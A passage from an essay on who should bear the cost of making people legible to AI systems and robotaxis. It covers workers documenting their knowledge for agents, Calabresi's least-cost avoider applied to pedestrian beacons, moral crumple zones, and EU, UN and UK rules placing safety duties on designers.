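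Recorded meetings raise a similar problem. An engineer who doubts that a product will be ready by March may tell four colleagues in a closed room but keep quiet if the whole company can search the transcript. The agent then finds a record in which everyone accepted March, and it books the advertising. A shorter record could be more accurate. If the group talks freely without a transcript and then writes down the date, the main risk and who is responsible, nobody has to defend tentative remarks later, and the agent still gets most of what it needs.

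### Bargaining power

Workers may also lose bargaining power when their knowledge becomes available to an agent. Platformer compares MCI to Taylorism, the practice of timing factory workers and breaking skilled jobs into simple motions so that managers could speed up the work and give it to cheaper workers. An analysis published by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ points out that employers are cutting jobs while using the remaining staff to improve the tools that automate work. It argues that employers have more power, but that workers can push back if they use their rights together.

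Suppose a payroll specialist is the only person who knows how to handle 40 awkward cases. If she left, her employer would face months of mistakes, so she is in a good position to ask for a raise. Once she has written down how to handle them, an agent can take on many of the cases, and she has less bargaining power. Employers have long asked for handover notes, and it's risky to depend on one person's memory. But a handover note usually prepares one successor, while an agent can use the same note in every office the company has.

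This affects how good the records are, as well as how fair it is to ask for them. Nobody can easily check whether the specialist has written down all 40 cases or only the 25 that anyone would have noticed. If she expects to lose her job because of the file, she has good reason to leave out the rest. Meta could record its employees' keystrokes without their cooperation, but an employer that wants to know why employees do things needs them to be willing to explain.

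## Who should bear the cost of adapting

The payroll specialist who writes down her 40 awkward cases does work that mostly benefits her employer. A cyclist who carries a beacon so that robotaxis can detect her also does work that benefits a company, but the company doesn't pay her. Even if the beacon works well, somebody has to decide who should provide it. Economists tend to ask who can prevent the harm most cheaply. Philosophers and lawyers also ask who created the risk and whether the people exposed to it agreed.

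### The least-cost avoider

Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar at Yale, set out the economic approach in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Coleman, in *The Costs of the Costs of Accidents*, calls it the most important book in half a century on the theory of tort, the law of compensation for harm. Calabresi wanted the law to charge the cost of an accident to the "cheapest cost avoider," the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the accidents it prevents.

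Pardolesi and Tassone explain in *Guido Calabresi on Torts* that, besides the costs of injuries and precautions, Calabresi wanted to reduce the costs of spreading losses and running the legal system. These two additional aims usually favour putting the duty on a company. It can spread the cost of a serious injury over millions of rides, whereas the same loss could ruin one pedestrian. A regulator can also inspect a fleet much more easily than it can check what everyone in a city is carrying.

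In an invented example, parked vans in a city of 500,000 people sometimes hide pedestrians from robotaxis. Either a $20 beacon for every resident or $5,000 of extra sensors for every robotaxi would prevent the same crashes.

| Robotaxis in the city | Cost of beacons | Cost of sensors |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10 million | $5 million |
| 2,000 | $10 million | $10 million |
| 5,000 | $10 million | $25 million |

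The company is the least-cost avoider when it has 1,000 robotaxis, but the residents are when it has 5,000, even though the only change is that the company bought more cars. Comparing costs may correctly identify the cheaper equipment, but it's a strange way to decide what people owe a company.

The prices also leave out injuries to people without a working beacon. Suppose the hidden-pedestrian crashes would otherwise cause $40 million in injuries, and one person in ten has left the beacon at home or let its battery run down. The beacons cost $10 million and leave $4 million in injuries, for a total of $14 million. That is still well below the $25 million for sensors on 5,000 cars, but all the remaining injuries happen to people without a working beacon, who may be children or visitors.

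Carrying a beacon also has drawbacks beyond its price, such as having to charge it and losing privacy. If the average resident would pay $30 to avoid these, the total cost of each beacon rises to $50. That makes $25 million for the whole city, the same as the sensors.

The company could test this by paying people to carry beacons. With 5,000 cars, it could buy everybody a beacon, have $15 million left over, and offer some of that to people who agree to carry one. If many refuse, the $20 price was too low. Payment would also address the complaint that residents bear the cost while the company profits. But the company could leave out the sensors only if everyone had to carry a beacon, which would take away residents' right to refuse.

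### When both sides should take care

Calabresi's test works best when one precaution makes the other unnecessary. If a factory puts a good fence around a robot, workers outside the fence don't need beacons. But at a street crossing, cars can slow down and pedestrians can look, and each precaution helps even if the other side takes one too. Here are invented annual costs for one crossing.

| Who takes care | Injuries | Precautions | Total |
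|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Pedestrians | $40,000 | $5,000 | $45,000 |
| Cars | $30,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Both | $5,000 | $15,000 | $20,000 |

If only one side could act, it should be the company, by slowing its cars, but the total cost is half as much when pedestrians look as well. The law therefore needs to give both a reason to take care, which it can do by making the company pay for injuries unless the pedestrian was careless. Pedestrians then look because they would otherwise bear the cost of their own injuries, and the company slows its cars because it has to pay when careful pedestrians are hurt.

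Under a different rule, the company pays only if its car failed to slow down. Both sides still take care, but pedestrians now bear the remaining $5,000 in injury costs. The company also has less reason to consider how many trips it runs, because it doesn't pay for injuries that happen despite careful driving. This favours the first rule when the company controls how much traffic there is.

Pedestrians have a strong reason to look before crossing whether or not they would be compensated, since a broken leg hurts even if somebody else pays for it. A company isn't injured when its car hits someone, so the prospect of having to pay matters more to the company. The threat of losing compensation also can't make a four-year-old careful. French law has taken this into account for ordinary motor vehicles since 1985. An injured pedestrian loses compensation only for an inexcusable fault that was the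 sole cause of the accident. People under 16 or over 70 keep it even then, unless they deliberately sought the injury.

### Who brought the risk

Many people think that whoever brings a new danger should bear the cost of making it safe, even if somebody else could do so for less. In 1972 the legal scholar George Fletcher made this view more precise, arguing that victims deserve compensation when somebody exposes them to a greater risk than they impose in return. Two drivers endanger each other about equally, so neither has a claim merely because the other was on the road. But a pedestrian poses almost no danger to a car, so she has a claim even if its owner was careful.

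This also explains the anger of pilots who would have to buy a transmitter to keep their right of way over drones. Glider pilots, for example, were flying in the same airspace before the drones arrived.

But whether a machine brings a new risk depends on what it is compared with. If a robotaxi replaces a human driver, pedestrians may be much safer. On Waymo's record, robotaxis would drive more than 13 times as many miles as human drivers before injuring as many pedestrians. The argument is much stronger for a delivery robot on a pavement that previously had no vehicles.

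Where robotaxis reduce the danger, that is a reason to allow them on the road, but it doesn't follow that pedestrians should have to do something in return. A hospital that switches to a safer drug does not usually ask patients to do some of the nurses' work.

### Fitting people to machines

Other objections concern freedom. In *The Fourth Revolution* (2014), the philosopher Luciano Floridi describes how people fit their surroundings to machines. Roboticists call the space a robot can reach its envelope. Floridi's example is the dishwasher. Manufacturers put a simple machine in a box instead of building a humanoid robot to wash dishes at the sink, and people learned to load it the way the machine needs. Floridi argues that societies have been building envelopes around computers on a far larger scale, mostly without noticing.

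He compares this to a marriage in which one partner does more and more of the housework but is stubborn, while the other is flexible but increasingly lazy. The flexible partner ends up living by the stubborn one's habits.

For most people, a dishwasher is worth adapting to. Its envelope, the space designed to suit the machine, is a small box, and anyone who dislikes loading it can still use the sink. A city's streets and an employer's software are much harder to avoid, so the people who use them have a stronger claim to a say in their design.

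In *Re-Engineering Humanity* (2018), law professor Brett Frischmann and philosopher Evan Selinger ask when people behave like simple machines, reversing the Turing test, which asks when a machine can pass for a person. One of their main examples is the "I agree" button on a website. Almost everyone clicks it without reading the contract, because the site makes clicking easy and reading pointless. They fear that people who spend much of their lives in settings like this will get used to responding automatically. They defend a freedom to be "off", meaning free from constant engineering of this kind.

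This applies to only some demands for predictability. A manager who approves 40 of an AI agent's steps a day without looking behaves much like someone who clicks "I agree". A woman with a beacon in her bag can still walk wherever she likes, so the beacon threatens her privacy more than her ability to think for herself. Some automatic behaviour also leaves people freer. A driver who keeps to the right out of habit has more attention left for a child on the pavement.

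Predictability isn't wrong in itself. The objection to requiring it is strongest when the requirement covers much of a person's day, serves somebody else's purposes and is hard to refuse. Meta's recording of its employees met all three conditions until the company made concessions.

### The cost of waiting

Supporters of legibility requirements can reply that people already do a lot to accommodate cars. They teach their children to stop at the kerb, wait for signals at empty junctions and wear bright clothing after dark. If people accept this for human drivers, who kill many of them, it seems hard to object to a small extra duty to accommodate a much safer machine.

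Delay can also lead to more deaths. Suppose a city has 100 road deaths a year, and robotaxis that are ready now would do a fifth of the driving and cut deaths from that driving by 80%, saving 16 lives a year. A more tolerant version, ready in two years, would cut those deaths by 90% and save 18. If the city waits for it, 32 people die whom the first version would have saved, and at two extra lives a year, the better version would take 16 years to make up the difference. If the first version needed pedestrians to carry a $20 beacon, most people would probably think the beacon worth it.

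The UK government uses a similar argument about the vehicles themselves. In its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), the Department for Transport proposes that self-driving cars should be as safe as a careful and competent human driver. It rejects a higher standard partly because that would delay the cars and the safety benefits it expects from them. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the proposed standard was too low for machines that don't get tired or drunk. The department also cites a DG Cities survey which found that a higher standard could greatly increase public support, so a stricter rule might speed up adoption in the long run.

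The argument from delay is good where it applies, and a principle is not reason enough to dismiss 32 deaths. But the argument justifies a duty on pedestrians only if the cars can't operate safely without that duty and enough people would comply. Given Waymo's record, the first condition is hard to meet on city streets. It may be easier to meet for small drones, which have trouble detecting aircraft that don't broadcast their position.

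Pedestrians' existing duties towards cars are also a weaker precedent than they seem, because many pedestrians never agreed to them and some places have started to relax them. If a government did need a temporary duty, it could write an end date into the law, so that the company had to justify the duty again once better sensors were available. Without an end date, the company would have little reason to develop a machine that no longer needed people's help.

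### The moral crumple zone

A duty to help the machine also makes it easier to blame whoever failed to help. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little control over. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, whereas the person who takes the blame protects the technology's reputation.

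One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water, and the tank that operators used to judge the level stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made a serious mistake, but the designers had given them misleading information. The plant's managers had known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe and chosen not to shut down the reactor.

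Certification rules can have a similar effect. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected, the pilots misread the situation, and all 228 people aboard died. Airbus had begun to replace the sensors on that model, but not yet on this aircraft. Elish explains that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, only the pilot is at fault under the rules, even though decades of research show that people are bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency.

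Requiring people to be legible to AI could work the same way. Suppose a regulator certifies a car as safe if it stops for every pedestrian who carries a beacon. If the car hits a pedestrian without one, it has still met the standard, so the pedestrian appears to be at fault.

After the Uber crash in Tempe, the city's police chief said within days that Uber would probably not be at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly at fault because she had been looking away from the road, but Uber had given her the job of watching an automated system for rare failures, which people do badly.

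Bystanders can end up in the crumple zone too, blamed for accidents that an automated system helped cause. Between 2015 and 2017, Google published the accident record of its test cars and attributed nearly all the crashes to human drivers, many of whom had hit a Google car from behind. Elish suggests that the cars may have driven more slowly or cautiously than people expected, in which case both sides contributed. Her explanation is plausible, but she doesn't test it. Judging it would require knowing how often human drivers hit each other from behind on the same streets.

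The person nearest an accident doesn't always get the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its operators couldn't tell from the display that anything was wrong. By the time the press reported the accidents, almost two years after the first, investigators had traced them to the manufacturer. That suggests keeping good records for robotaxis and office agents, and not blaming anyone until somebody has examined those records.

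Elish was writing mainly about public opinion, not legal liability. But the two can affect each other, since people who believe an accident was their own fault may never make a claim.

### What the law asks of designers

Current laws and draft rules in Europe and at the United Nations put the duty to adapt almost entirely on the companies that make the machine or are responsible for it.

| Rule | When it applies | Human behaviour it covers |
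|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, 2 August 2028 for AI inside products | Errors that arise from interaction with people |
| EU Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Predictable misuse |
| UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping | In force since 22 January 2021 | Foreseeable situations in which a crash is preventable |
| UN draft Regulation 185 on automated driving | End of January 2027 at the earliest | Whatever a competent and careful driver could handle |
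| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed on 20 May 2024, safety principles still in draft | Whatever a careful and competent driver could handle |

They limit the duty indirectly, through words such as "foreseeable", "preventable" and "careful", without giving designers general permission to assume that people will obey the law.

#### The European Union

Article 15 of the AI Act requires developers to make high-risk AI systems "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including any that arise when people interact with them. This duty of tolerance will apply directly to few of the machines that share space with people. Cars fall under separate vehicle law, and in July 2026 an amendment moved machinery out of the Act's direct technical requirements, as Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains. An office agent that tidies a client list isn't a high-risk system,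 though one that ranks job applicants is.

The same amendment postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to the dates listed in Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. Factory robots may eventually face similar duties under the Machinery Regulation, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) requires the European Commission to add safety requirements for high-risk AI to it. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's main obligations, according to Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026).

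The Machinery Regulation already requires manufacturers to plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse, which means use that the instructions don't intend but that may result from readily predictable human behaviour. For example, a worker might reach past a paused robot arm to save time. The manufacturer can't deal with that hazard simply by forbidding the behaviour in the manual.

The regulation also sets an order for safety measures. The manufacturer first has to remove the danger through design as far as possible, and then add guards or other protection. Warnings and training come last, for the risks that remain. For machines that learn and act with some autonomy, the regulation also requires designers, where relevant, to make them communicate to operators what they are going to do and why, in a way the operators can understand.

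#### The United Nations

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways without the driver's input. It comes closest to relying on people to obey the law, because the system may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists. But the car must still cope with someone who ignores the ban. At speeds up to 60 km/h, it must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at walking pace (up to 5 km/h). At higher speeds, it only has to take steps that reduce the chance of a collision.

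The regulation also makes designers allow for speeding drivers. Before changing lanes, an automated car must assume that a vehicle just beyond the range of its rear sensors is approaching at 30 km/h above the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. Designers don't have to allow for anyone driving faster than that.

For drivers who cut in, the limit depends on time. If v is how much faster the automated car is going, in metres per second, it must avoid a crash when the time to collision is more than

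v / 12 + 0.35 seconds

The formula assumes the automated car takes 0.35 seconds to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s². If a car cuts in while travelling 10 m/s (36 km/h) slower, the threshold is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 m. The other car must also have been visibly moving sideways for at least 0.72 seconds. If it cuts in closer than 11.8 m, this guarantee no longer applies, though the automated car still has a general duty to avoid any collision it safely can.

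Whether a crash counts as preventable depends on the imaginary driver that regulators compare the automated car with. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022) compared four such drivers. Three of them, including one based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, either did nothing or braked fully once they identified a danger. The fourth slowed early when trouble looked possible, as defensive drivers do, and could therefore prevent more crashes. The researchers who ran the comparison had designed the fourth model, so they had an interest in the result. But whoever designed the model, comparing the car with a more defensive driver shifts some of the duty to prevent crashes from people to the machine, without changing the rules for how people should behave.

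Draft Regulation 185 would cover automated driving much more broadly. UN News (2026) reported in June that it would probably take effect in about a month, but a treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives countries six months to object. More than a fifth of them would have to object to block it. A companion draft of global technical rules is meant for countries, such as the United States, that use a different approval system. The draft says the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), and that it should reduce the severity of any collision it can't avoid. The draft sets no numerical performance standard and would not automatically change US law.

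The word "cause" leaves room for argument. If somebody runs across a motorway, a manufacturer may say that the runner caused the crash. But the draft regulation treats more than lawful behaviour as relevant. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* records that one of the draft's annexes lists animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. Animals can't follow traffic rules, so designers have to plan for at least some road users that will never follow them.

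Manufacturers would still have a good deal of freedom. Draft guidance on GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* page calls for them to explain how they decide what a competent and careful driver would do, without favoring any one method. That suits a rule for many countries, but it also lets a company choose the standard of human driving by which regulators will judge its car. Regulators will have to check that choice as carefully as the car's test results.

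#### The United Kingdom

The Automated Vehicles Act requires the government to write safety principles and use them when deciding whether a vehicle may drive itself. The consultation on the draft closed on 9 September 2026, and BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, expects the final version to go to Parliament in 2027.

All ten draft principles concern the vehicle. It should obey traffic law, anticipate hazards and take particular care around people such as children and disabled pedestrians. It should also behave predictably and signal its intentions clearly, so here again the machine must be legible to people. The principles mention people who follow traffic rules only to describe the human drivers the government will compare the vehicle with. They don't say that a vehicle may rely on everyone around it to follow those rules.

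The principle that vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users" would make it difficult for a company to rely on beacons. A fleet that reduced total injuries but became more dangerous to people without a beacon would seem to violate it.

The Act also removes one moral crumple zone. While an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives, and a company has to answer for the vehicle instead. This matters because the law would let that person read or watch a film.

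Bystanders have less protection. Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car must compensate people the car injures, but it can pay less if the injured person was partly at fault. Britain's history with seat belts suggests that such reductions could turn a voluntary beacon into something close to a legal duty. In 1975, eight years before the law required drivers to wear seat belts, the Court of Appeal held in *Froom v Butcher* that people who don't wear one should usually lose 25% of their compensation if a belt would have prevented their injuries altogether.

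If courts treated beacons the same way, a pedestrian with £100,000 of injuries could lose £25,000 for not carrying one, although Parliament had never required it. Parliament could prevent this by stating that not carrying a device is not a fault. Many US states have similarly stopped defendants from using an unworn seat belt to reduce what they owe.
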